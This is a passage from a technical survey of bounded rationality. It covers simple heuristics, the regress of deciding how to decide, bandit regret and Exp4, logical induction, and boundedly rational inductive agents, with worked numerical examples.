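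Pollock admits that this works only if simple plans for single goals are usually worth having, the value of two plans together is usually the sum of their separate values, and the agent can spot exceptions and repair them without starting again. The investment and its hedge were one such exception. If each loses money on its own, an agent that considers one purchase at a time will buy neither. Pollock allows changes that add several plans at once, but 40 possible purchases make 780 pairs and more than a trillion groups, and his theory does not specify which ones to consider.

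Pollock's agent gives up the search for the best of all possible plans, but it still maximises among the master plans it has constructed, preferring the one with the highest expected value. It needs probabilities to calculate expected values, so the bet on pi is as difficult as before. According to a review of Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting*, his question is how agents with limited memory and calculating power could be optimally designed. On that reading, the designer does the optimising, as in bounded optimality.

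### When a simple rule predicts better

The simple methods discussed so far are concessions to limited computing power. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. Their best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person goes through cues such as whether a city is a capital or has a top football team, starting with the most reliable. The person stops at the first cue that only one of the cities has and judges that city to be larger.

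In take-the-best, no number of later cues can outweigh an earlier one. Preferences with this structure violate continuity, one of the expected utility axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses take-the-best among the alternatives to that axiom.

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. They tested each method in 20 environments, on the data used to fit it and on new cases. Regression fit the original data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better.

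An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a cue correctly identifies the larger city 70% of the time in each of three regions. Two learners don't know this, and each has nine practice pairs, three from each region. The simple learner uses all nine pairs to decide whether to follow the cue or do the opposite. The more careful learner decides separately for each region, using only that region's three pairs.

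| | Correct on practice pairs | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all regions | 72% | 66% |
| A separate rule for each region | 79% | 61% |

The careful learner fits the practice pairs better because it can adapt to chance patterns in each region. But with only three pairs from a region, there is about a 22% chance that the cue is wrong in most of them, and then the learner gets that region's rule backwards.

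This result is awkward for the idea that more effort leads to better decisions, because here the simpler method takes less effort and is more accurate. It is less of a problem for Bayesian decision theory, because multiple regression is not the Bayesian ideal. An ideal Bayesian agent would consider how likely the regions were to differ before relying on three pairs. By its own probabilities, such an agent can never expect the regional figures to make its decisions worse.

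Whether a simple rule such as take-the-best is a good choice depends on the environment, so the comparison does not show that simple rules are better in general. If the cue were right only 30% of the time in one region, and the learner had plenty of practice pairs, separate rules would be right 70% of the time and a single rule only 57%. An agent therefore also needs a way to tell which rule suits which environment, and someone has to work out the order of the cues.

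### The regress

This need to choose a method lies behind an old objection to theories of bounded choice. It runs as follows:

1. An agent with limited resources has to use some method to choose among its options.
2. Methods differ in what they cost and how well they work, so a rational agent uses the best one.
3. Finding the best method also takes resources.
4. The agent therefore needs a method for choosing a method, and steps 2 and 3 apply to that choice as well.
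5. No agent can make infinitely many choices before it acts.

If all five claims are true, no bounded agent can ever choose rationally. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) uses the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. To pick an amount, the saver has to choose a method, such as following a rule of thumb or building a financial model. The saver then has to decide how to choose between those methods, and so on.

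The stakes limit how much deliberation can be worthwhile. If the best and worst bottles of vinegar in a shop differ in value by €2, and a minute is worth 20 cents, then spending more than ten minutes on the choice, including any time spent deciding how to choose, loses more than it could gain. A shopper can know this without solving a higher-level problem. But the limit only rules out extreme waste, since someone who spends nine minutes when one would have been enough is still within it.

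Some philosophers reject the second claim. According to Thorstad, Elster's solution was to stop deliberating at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that satisficing raises the same questions, because the agent has to decide what aspiration level to set, in what order to examine the options, and when to lower its standard. People often deliberate about these things. Elster might answer that they don't need to, and can start with whatever standard comes to mind. That would stop the regress, but as the house sale showed, such a standard can be good or bad, and this answer provides no way to tell which.

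The fourth claim is false under bounded optimality, since an agent that is already running a program doesn't have to choose one. The objection then applies to the designer, who is also bounded. It might not apply if the agent was designed by natural selection, which does not deliberate. But the method natural selection produced may not be the best one, or even a good one for the problems people now face.

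### Following the regress to its limit

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, takes the opposite approach and follows the whole regress. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number but does not know whether it is prime, so Lipman treats the answer as uncertain to the agent, much as Halpern and colleagues do with their impossible states.

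Let D₀ be the set of the two actions. The agent could also calculate first, so let D₁ contain every procedure that may calculate something about the payoffs before choosing an action. The agent may not know how long these calculations take or whether they will work, so D₂ adds procedures for investigating that, and so on. Each set contains the one before it. Lipman asks whether the sequence ever reaches a set that already contains every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

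Combining all the sets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on does not generally produce a complete set. For example, a procedure might start with a calculation from the first level, continue with one from the second, and keep moving up forever. Each set covers only finitely many levels, so none of them contains this procedure, and neither does their combination. Lipman therefore adds the missing procedures and continues the sequence past all the finite levels, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the sequence eventually reaches a complete set, provided no single calculation draws on too many levels at once.

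The transfinite part may be unnecessary for real machines. Lipman shows that the ordinary infinite sequence is enough if every calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of levels, and every procedure has a maximum number of steps.

Once the set is complete, there is no further level at which the agent might be choosing badly. Lipman concludes that a theorist can consistently describe an agent as boundedly rational and assume that it takes the option it perceives as best. The agent doesn't have to think through the sequence, because only the theorist constructs it.

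This answers the charge that such theories contradict themselves, but it does little to help an agent choose well. The proof shows that a complete set exists without showing how to construct one, and Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given, even if they are "totally inaccurate". An agent that takes the gamble on the 500-digit number because it likes how the digits look still counts as choosing optimally. Lipman expects perceptions to depend on how a problem is presented. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice that the second strategy on the list is always better than the first, but may not notice if the better strategy is number 20,000.

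Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* examines whether optimising is enough for rationality, using the infinite regress as one of its three topics. Thorstad cites a result by Mongin that is less encouraging than Lipman's. In Mongin's model, the regress has a solution only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the facts are, in which case the agent might as well not deliberate.

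### Good thinking and bad choices

Thorstad links the regress to a second puzzle, in which a sensible way of deciding leads to a choice that seems irrational. Suppose someone wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. They reject an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and book a barely adequate one near the top of their price range. Satisficing may well have been a sensible way to search, but they would probably switch if someone pointed out the better room. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", a paradox Thorstad would like to avoid.

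One way to avoid it is to say that any choice is rational if it results from rational deliberation, which was Simon's later view. Thorstad's counterexample uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. Their policy of trusting quick answers may still be a good one. Suppose that quick answers are wrong one time in ten, a mistake loses 10 points, and checking an answer loses 2. Checking every answer would then lose 2 points each time to save an average of 1. But it would be odd to call the answer of 10 cents rational just because it resulted from a sensible policy.

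The other way is to lower the standard and count any good-enough choice as rational. The philosopher Michael Slote defends this with the case of a homeowner who asks a satisfactory price even though the house would sell just as quickly and surely at a higher one. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational. This objection doesn't apply to Simon's house seller, who has to answer each offer before she sees the next and so never turns down a higher price available at the same moment. Satisficing is therefore easier to defend as a way of searching than as a standard for judging what the search finds.

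Thorstad's solution is to judge each level separately, by whether the agent did the best thing at that level. Suppose satisficing takes time worth $5 and finds rooms worth $100 on average, while comparing every room takes time worth $30 and finds rooms worth $115. Satisficing is then the rational way to search, since it nets $95, while comparing every room nets $85. But if satisficing leads the agent to book a room worth $90 when one worth $130 was available at the same price, the booking is still irrational. The two verdicts are compatible because the cost of searching counts against a way of searching but not against a booking.

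This also removes the regress. How much to save for retirement and how to decide on that amount are separate problems, and each has an answer even if no one has solved the problem above it. People probably face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberate about deliberation beyond that. Thorstad adds that they may handle the higher levels largely by feeling, such as a sense that an answer came too easily.

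The solution works as an account of what makes a choice right, but it is less help with making one, because a problem can have an answer that the agent has no feasible way to find. Judging bookings and other actions by the full maximising standard also brings back the difficulty with pi. If that standard requires coherent probabilities, the person who takes the certain 0.6 now counts as thinking sensibly, but acting on a lucky hunch still counts as the rational action.

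### Choosing a toolbox

Many defenders of simple rules think the mind contains a toolbox of them, each suited to certain situations. An agent with this toolbox doesn't have to optimise when it makes a decision. But the toolbox has to fit the environment, and Rich and colleagues argued in 2021 that adapting it to fit can itself be intractable.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent faces seven kinds of situation at work and seven at home, and has room for two rules. Rule A handles everything at work and rule B handles everything at home. Rule C handles four kinds of situation in each place, and rule D handles two others in each. An agent that picks its rules one at a time starts with C, which handles eight kinds. It then adds D, which handles four more, whereas A or B would add only three. Together, C and D cover 12 of the 14 kinds. Replacing either one with A or B would reduce that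 number, so an agent that changes one rule at a time never discovers that A and B together cover all 14.

With four rules, one could try every pair. But there are more than ten billion ways to choose 10 rules out of 50, and this kind of problem, called maximum coverage, is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no feasible process can reliably find the best toolbox, whether that process is learning, natural selection or deliberate design. A real toolbox also needs a way to recognise which rule fits the situation.

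Defenders of toolboxes can reply that a good toolbox is enough, and that real environments may be easier than the worst case. In the simplified problem, adding one rule at a time always covers at least about 63% as many kinds of situation as the best toolbox of the same size. But defenders then need evidence that people's rules suit their environment, and can't rely on the assumption that adaptation finds the best rules. An agent can collect some of that evidence itself by using a rule repeatedly and recording how much reward it gets.

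## Judging agents over many decisions: regret and logical induction

An agent that faces many decisions can be judged by comparing its total reward with what other rules would have earned. Suppose it faces the bet on pi 1,000 times, with a different remote digit each time and a certain 0.6 as the alternative. If half of the digits are 1s, an agent that knew them all would earn 800, while always betting earns 500 and always taking the 0.6 earns 600. The standard in classical decision theory is 800. If no feasible rule can predict the digits, a fairer standard is the most that a feasible rule would have earned, which here is 600. Judging the total also reduces the effect of luck, since one lucky hunch barely changes the result of 1,000 bets.

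### Regret

Computer scientists study such sequences as bandit problems, a name that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round the agent picks one of K options and sees the reward of that option only. Let r_t be the reward it receives in round t, and r_t(j) the reward it would have received by following rule j. Its regret after T rounds, against a set of N rules, is

R(T) = max_j Σ r_t(j) − Σ r_t,

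where both sums run over all T rounds. In the example, an agent that always bets has a regret of 600 − 500 = 100. The usual requirement, sometimes called Hannan consistency, is that regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero or below as T grows.

Like additive error, regret depends on the unit of utility but not on its zero point. Whether regret per round goes to zero depends on neither. Under this requirement, the designer also doesn't have to search for the best program, because the agent learns which rules do well by using them. But as with bounded optimality, an agent can meet the requirement and still do badly if every rule in the set is bad.

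No deterministic agent can meet the requirement on every possible sequence. Anyone who can predict its choices can give a reward of 0 to the option it is about to pick and 1 to the other. The agent then earns nothing, while at least one of "always pick A" and "always pick B" earns T/2 or more. This strategy doesn't work against an agent that picks at random in a way nobody can predict.

### The Exp4 algorithm

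Peter Auer and colleagues published a method of this kind, Exp4, in 2002. It treats the rules as advisers and gives each a weight. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a simple version for rewards between 0 and 1. All advisers start with equal weight, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each adviser recommends an option, or gives probabilities for choosing among the options.
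2. The agent averages the recommendations, using the advisers' weights, and draws an option at random from the result.
3. It records the loss on that option (1 minus the reward) and divides it by the probability with which it picked the option. For every other option it records an estimated loss of 0.
4. It charges each adviser the estimated loss of whatever that adviser recommended.
5. It makes each adviser's weight proportional to exp(−η × the adviser's total estimated loss), where η sets the speed of learning.

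The division in step 3 compensates for the rounds in which the agent did not try the option. If the agent picks an option with probability p, it records loss/p when it picks that option and 0 when it doesn't, so the recorded loss averages out to the true loss.

Suppose 750 of 1,000 equally weighted advisers recommend A and 250 recommend B. The agent picks B, which had a probability of 0.25, and earns nothing. The estimated loss of B is 1/0.25 = 4. With η = 0.0263, each of the 250 advisers loses about 10% of its weight relative to the others, since exp(−0.0263 × 4) ≈ 0.90. If the advisers all gave the same advice again, the agent would pick B with a probability of about 0.23.

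Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof shows that the agent's regret, averaged over its random draws, is at most

(ln N)/η + ηTK/2.

Slow learning makes the first term large, because the agent takes a long time to find the good advisers. Fast learning makes the second term large, because the agent reacts too strongly to its noisy estimates. The best compromise is η = √(2 ln N / (TK)), which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of

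√(2TK ln N).

With 10,000 rounds, 2 options and 1,000 advisers, this is √(2 × 10,000 × 2 × 6.91) ≈ 526, or about 0.05 a round. (The printed theorem has N and K the wrong way round, but the proof gives the formula above.)

Other published regret bounds for Exp4 have larger constants. The bound in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) is 2.63√(TK ln N), which is 978 for the same numbers, and the one in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is 1,289. These are looser upper limits, so they don't conflict with 526. *Explore no more* (2015) confirms the smaller constant and also shows that in any single run of this example, a modified version of Exp4 has a 95% probability of keeping its regret to at most about 1,336.

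Better algorithms could not slow the growth of regret much. According to *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024), no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(TK ln(N/K)) when there are more advisers than options. In the example, the logarithmic factor becomes ln 500 ≈ 6.2 instead of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

The bound depends on the number of advisers only through its logarithm, because the agent learns something from each result about every adviser that recommended the option it chose. If the agent instead treated each adviser as a separate slot machine, the bound would be about 11,750, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds.

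A bounded agent could learn from far more advisers than it has time to run. If every program of 300 bits were an adviser, the regret bound over a million rounds with two options would still be only about 0.03 a round. But Exp4 consults every adviser and updates every weight in each round, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of advisers, and there are 2^300 such programs.

### A market in mathematical claims

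Exp4 can learn to take the certain 0.6 without assigning a probability to a digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar test to the agent's probabilities. The agent's rivals are traders who try to make money from its mistakes.

Every day, the agent publishes prices for shares in mathematical sentences, and it has to buy and sell at those prices. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 0.5. Meanwhile, a slow proof process adds theorems to a public list. Traders are programs that take the prices up to day n as input and output that day's trades. An efficient trader runs in time polynomial in n.

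Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader never risks more than $5. After 100 days it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

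A trader can exploit the market without a proof of any sentence it holds shares in. Suppose the list contains a proof that at least one of two claims is true, but neither claim has its own proof. If shares in one cost 20 cents and shares in the other cost 30 cents, the trader can buy ten of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10. A trader that can keep buying at those prices exploits the market.

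A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this condition as a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. An agent may have incoherent probabilities, as long as no fast program can keep profiting from them forever.

They also prove that a computer can produce such prices. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

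For this search to work, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It would buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and so profit whatever price the agent chose. With the restriction, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 has to do neither at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price. The agent can therefore have beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction, as it must under the fifth requirement for a bounded theory.

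### What follows for the digits of pi

Suppose that, over a long series of remote decimal digits, the agent values a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 at 15 cents. A trader can sell the agent one share for each digit. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader takes in 15 cents per share and pays out 10 on average, and it can survive a bad run by keeping its stakes small. To avoid exploitation, the agent has to move its price toward 10 cents.

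Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for digits that appear random, in the sense that no efficient method, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can pick out a series of them in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. For binary digits the price approaches 50 cents, so the bet on a remote digit is worth about 0.5, and an agent with these probabilities prefers the certain 0.6.

Unlike the laws of probability, this criterion distinguishes digits that are easy to compute from digits that are hard to compute. On day n, an efficient trader has time to work out the n-th digit of pi and bet on it, so the agent's price for the correct answer has to approach $1. If no fast method exists, the trader doesn't have time to work out digit number 2^n, and a price of 50 cents can be reasonable.

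A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A trader can buy the claim "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price is low, wait for someone to run the program, and repeat. The inductor therefore has to become confident in the claim about input n by day n, however long the program takes to run. Its probabilities for the three separate outputs must also eventually add up to about 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

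Logical induction is the best answer so far to what probability a bounded agent should give the digit. But only the traders have to be efficient. The algorithm that outdoes them all is extremely slow, its guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The best feasible estimate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) defines the same kind of probability without a market or a sequence of days. Kosoy considers yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a known distribution. An estimator gives each question a number between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), much as in the Brier score. Roughly, a polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average error as the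 questions get larger.

For remote binary digits of pi, an estimator that always answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Always answering 0.6 is slightly worse, at ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.26. If someone found a fast method that settled a tenth of the digits, always answering 0.5 would no longer be optimal, because using the method on those digits and answering 0.5 on the rest would lower the average error to 0.225.

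Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions and behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are also fast, unlike Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. But they share two difficulties with bounded-optimal programs. Knowing that an optimal estimator exists does not give an agent a way to find it, and which estimator is optimal depends on the distribution of questions.

### Options the agent never takes

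In the bet on pi, an agent with good feasible probabilities only needs to maximise expected utility, because the digit is the same whatever the agent does. In general, the agent also needs to estimate what would happen if it took each option, including those it will turn down.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how this can go wrong in a simple choice between taking $5 and taking $10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff given each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is conditional, so both sides get their money back if the agent takes the $5.

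The trader's bet pushes the agent's estimate for the $10 down to about zero, so the agent takes the $5. This cancels the bet, which was conditional on taking the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. Other traders may have better estimates, but they have too little money to change the agent's, and any conditional bets they make on the $10 are cancelled too. The agent goes on taking the $5 forever and never tests its estimate for the $10, even though its probabilities meet the criterion for a logical inductor and all its beliefs about taking the $5 are accurate.

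In this case the agent could prove what reward each option gives before choosing one. But feasible probabilities are meant for problems where such proofs are too hard to find.

### Forced exploration

An agent can test its beliefs about an option by sometimes taking it. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an option whenever its inductor's probability that it will do so is below a small threshold ε. The inductor can then never assign probability 1 to the agent refusing the $10. A trader who bets that the $10 pays nothing sometimes loses, and the agent learns to take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. Exp4 also tests options through its random draws. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that Exp4 doesn't need a separate step of trying options uniformly at random, so it can avoid trying an option that no adviser recommends.

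Exploration can be harmful. If an agent takes a disastrous option with probability 0.001 at each decision, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 decisions. Reducing ε postpones the disaster but also slows learning.

Garrabrant's more basic objection is that taking an option to explore may not have the same consequences as choosing it. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the probability that its inductor gave to its taking the $5. With ε = 0.01, an agent that usually takes the $5 gets about $104 a round, and one that usually takes the $10 gets about $11. But the inductor doesn't know in advance when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same in those rounds as in the others. When the agent explores, taking the $10 therefore always brings in $5 more, so it learns to take the $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus.

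Some decision theorists would approve, since the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses. This is the dispute over Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down extra money. Forced exploration commits the agent to one side because of how it collects data, without any argument that this side is right.

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when the agent knows something that a predictor doesn't. A poker player who bets only on strong hands reveals that they are strong, so betting on some weak hands too is a better strategy. But a player who considers only the weak hand they hold will see no reason to bet. A classical agent can avoid this by choosing a policy for all hands before seeing any. Garrabrant knows of no way for a logical inductor to do the same with mathematical facts, because it has no fixed set of starting beliefs to go back to.

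Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the meaning of regret ambiguous when rewards depend on the agent's earlier choices. Suppose a neighbour helps the agent each week if the agent helped the week before. The agent gains 0.8 when it is helped and loses 0.2 when it helps. An agent that always helps gains 0.6 a week overall, but its regret is 0.2 a week, because the neighbour's help that week is already settled and refusing would have avoided that loss. An agent that never helps gains nothing and has no regret.

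Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case where rewards depend on the probability p that the agent picks option A. The reward for A is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for option B is p/4 higher.

| Probability of picking A | A pays | B pays | Agent's average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

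The agent earns the most by always picking A, but this also maximises its regret. To minimise regret, it has to pick B every time, which also minimises its reward. If B gave the same reward as A, regret would be zero at every value of p, even though always picking A would still earn three times as much as never picking it.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, because an adversary would need an agent's program, the exact state of its machine and all its sensor inputs to predict it. They still think a theory of rational choice should not depend on the ability to randomise. An agent that cannot randomise may face an option that carries a reward only if the agent rejects it, and then the agent cannot keep its regret low whatever it chooses. They conclude that a theory of bounded choice should judge an agent by the rewards it receives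 and ignore the rewards of options it did not take.

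## Boundedly rational inductive agents

A theory that doesn't use the rewards of options the agent did not take needs another way to identify bad choices. Oesterheld and colleagues pair every rule for choosing with a promise, which is a prediction of the reward that following the rule will bring. If a rule's promises keep exceeding the reward the agent expects, the agent may go on ignoring the rule only if tests have shown that its promises are too high. An agent that meets this standard is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

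### Choices, estimates and promises

The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round t it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory assigns a reward only to the chosen option, so it does not require determining what the others would have yielded. The options can change from round to round and can depend on what the agent did earlier. The agent tries only to maximise the reward of the current round.

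The agent chooses an option in each round and estimates the reward e_t that it will receive. Each hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. The set of hypotheses might be all three-layer neural networks or all programs of up to 8 megabytes. Most of the theorems use the set of all programs that run within some time limit.

A hypothesis can specialise by promising 0 in most rounds. For example, a hypothesis that is useful only for chess can promise 0 whenever the decision is about something else. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasts this with the usual regret standard, which generally compares the agent with the adviser that does best overall.

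Oesterheld and colleagues show why an agent can't simply try out different rules and follow those that earn the most on average. Suppose the agent sees a list of numbers each round and receives whichever number it picks. One rule always picks the largest number. A worse rule picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tries the better rule only on lists like 0.2 and 0.4, and the worse rule only on lists like 0.6 and 0.9, the better rule averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, so the agent follows the worse rule.

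Choosing at random which rule to test would remove this bias, but promises remove it without randomness. The better rule promises 0.4 on lists like 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent gets 0.4 whenever it tries the rule on them. The agent therefore has no evidence against the rule when it promises 0.9 on the other lists.

### No overestimation, and coverage

A BRIA has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, which means that

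(1/T) Σ (e_t − r_t),

summed over the first T rounds, goes to zero or below as T grows. Without this condition, the agent could estimate a reward of 1 in every round, and no hypothesis could ever promise more.

The other condition, coverage, is about hypotheses that do promise more. The agent rejects a hypothesis in every round in which h_t is greater than e_t. A test set for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

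Σ (r_t − h_t),

summed over the rounds in the test set so far. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose the rewards in a hypothesis's early tests fall short of what it promised by a total of 5, and match its promises exactly from then on. Its record stays at −5, so the agent eventually has to stop rejecting it. If a hypothesis promises 0.01 too much in every test, its record falls by 1 every 100 tests, so the agent can reject it forever, but only if the agent keeps testing the hypothesis. If a hypothesis never promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent doesn't have to test it.

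### Learning to bet on pi

In Oesterheld and colleagues' repeated version of the bet on pi, the agent chooses in round t between the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a guaranteed payment x_t. If half of these digits are 1s and the agent cannot predict them, it should bet when x_t is below 0.5 and take the payment when x_t is above 0.5.

To see what each condition adds, let x_t alternate between 0.3 and 0.6. On average per round, always taking the payment earns 0.45, always betting earns 0.5, and the right policy earns 0.55.

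The ban on overestimation does not by itself restrict the agent's choices. The agent could pick the worse option in every round, earn an average of 0.4, and estimate 0 each time.

Now suppose the agent must also cover the hypothesis that always recommends the payment and promises exactly x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record is always 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least x_t, and they average at least 0.45. Since the agent does not overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.45. This excludes the agent that always picks the worse option, but still allows one that always takes the payment or always bets.

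Next, add a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average in tests, because an agent that cannot predict the digits cannot arrange to test it mainly on 0s. Its record therefore rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. Further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push this lower limit towards 0.5. (A promise of exactly 0.5 would not work. The record would drift up and down by chance, and the agent could reject the hypothesis each time the record reached a new low.)

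The agent's estimates are now at least 0.6 in half of the rounds and at least about 0.5 in the rest, so its rewards must average at least 0.55. Without predicting the digits, it can achieve this only by betting when x_t is 0.3 and taking the payment when x_t is 0.6, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, and doing so doesn't require it to assign a probability to any digit.

### An auction among hypotheses

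Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one from an auction. Every hypothesis has a stock of play money, which starts at zero, and each round goes as follows:

1. Hypothesis number i receives an allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t.
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
3. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
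4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose the certain payment is 0.6 in every round and the digits in the first two rounds are both 0. Hypothesis 1 recommends the bet on the digit and promises 0.9. Hypothesis 2 recommends the payment and promises 0.6.

| Round | Money of hypothesis 1 | Its bid | Money of hypothesis 2 | Its bid | Agent's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
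| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Bet | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 | Bet | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Payment | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Payment | 0.6 |

Hypothesis 1 wins twice and loses all its money. Its third allowance is too small to win again, so hypothesis 2 wins with a bid of 0.46 and makes a profit. From round 4 on, hypothesis 2 can always afford to bid 0.6, and it breaks even whenever it wins.

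Hypothesis 1 will still win occasionally, because it keeps receiving allowances. But it now loses at least 0.1 on average each time it wins, and its allowances over a million rounds add up to only about 14. On average, it can win at most about 130 of the first million rounds.

The same accounts show why the agent does not overestimate in the long run. Over the four rounds, the winning bids add up to 2.558 and the rewards to 1.2, an overestimate of 1.358. This equals the 2.604 paid out in allowances minus the 1.246 that the hypotheses still have. Because no hypothesis can go into debt, the total overestimate cannot exceed the total of all allowances. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the allowances add up to only about 24 over a million rounds, or about 0.00002 a round.

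The auction also ensures coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, it must have too little money to bid what it promises, since otherwise the winning bid would have been at least that high. Its money is therefore below 1, even though its total allowance grows without limit. It can only have lost the rest in rounds that it won, which are its tests, so its record must go to minus infinity.

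Hypotheses need an unlimited total allowance because even a good one may have bad luck in its first tests. The agent therefore has to keep returning to hypotheses that have done badly, including disastrous ones. Oesterheld told Filan that logical induction avoids this problem because a new trader with very little money barely affects the prices, whereas an agent cannot follow a recommendation just a little.

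The agent learns faster if good hypotheses receive money early and bad ones receive little, but it doesn't know in advance which are good. With allowances of 1/(t × i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save up 0.5. With 1/(√t × i²), which also meets the theory's requirements, it needs only about 660. But these larger allowances raise the limit on the average overestimate after a million rounds from 0.00002 to about 0.003, so the agent could follow bad advice for much longer.

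### Computing power

The auction adds very little computation. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to at most g(t), the agent can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and adds new ones slowly. For example, q(t) could be log log t, which is still below 3 in round 1,000,000 and below 6 in round 10^100. Oesterheld explains that logical induction is far slower because it has to find balanced prices, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid.

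The agent needs at least some extra time. If it ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option that the agent was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but it could never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option. So if the agent faces real choices and estimates less than 1 infinitely often, it must exceed its hypotheses' time limit. A BRIA therefore cannot compete with every program that its own machine could run, whereas a bounded-optimal program does so by definition.

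### Guaranteed and unpredictable payoffs

The argument about the certain payment in the bet on pi applies much more generally. Suppose that in each round the agent can quickly identify an option with a reward of at least L_t, and can also quickly calculate L_t. Then the average reward of a BRIA that covers all hypotheses within the relevant time limit is, in the long run, at least the average of L_t. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_t. The option always yields at least the promised reward, so the agent cannot reject the hypothesis forever. For a salesperson with a new list of cities each round, any fast method of finding a reasonably short tour provides such an option.

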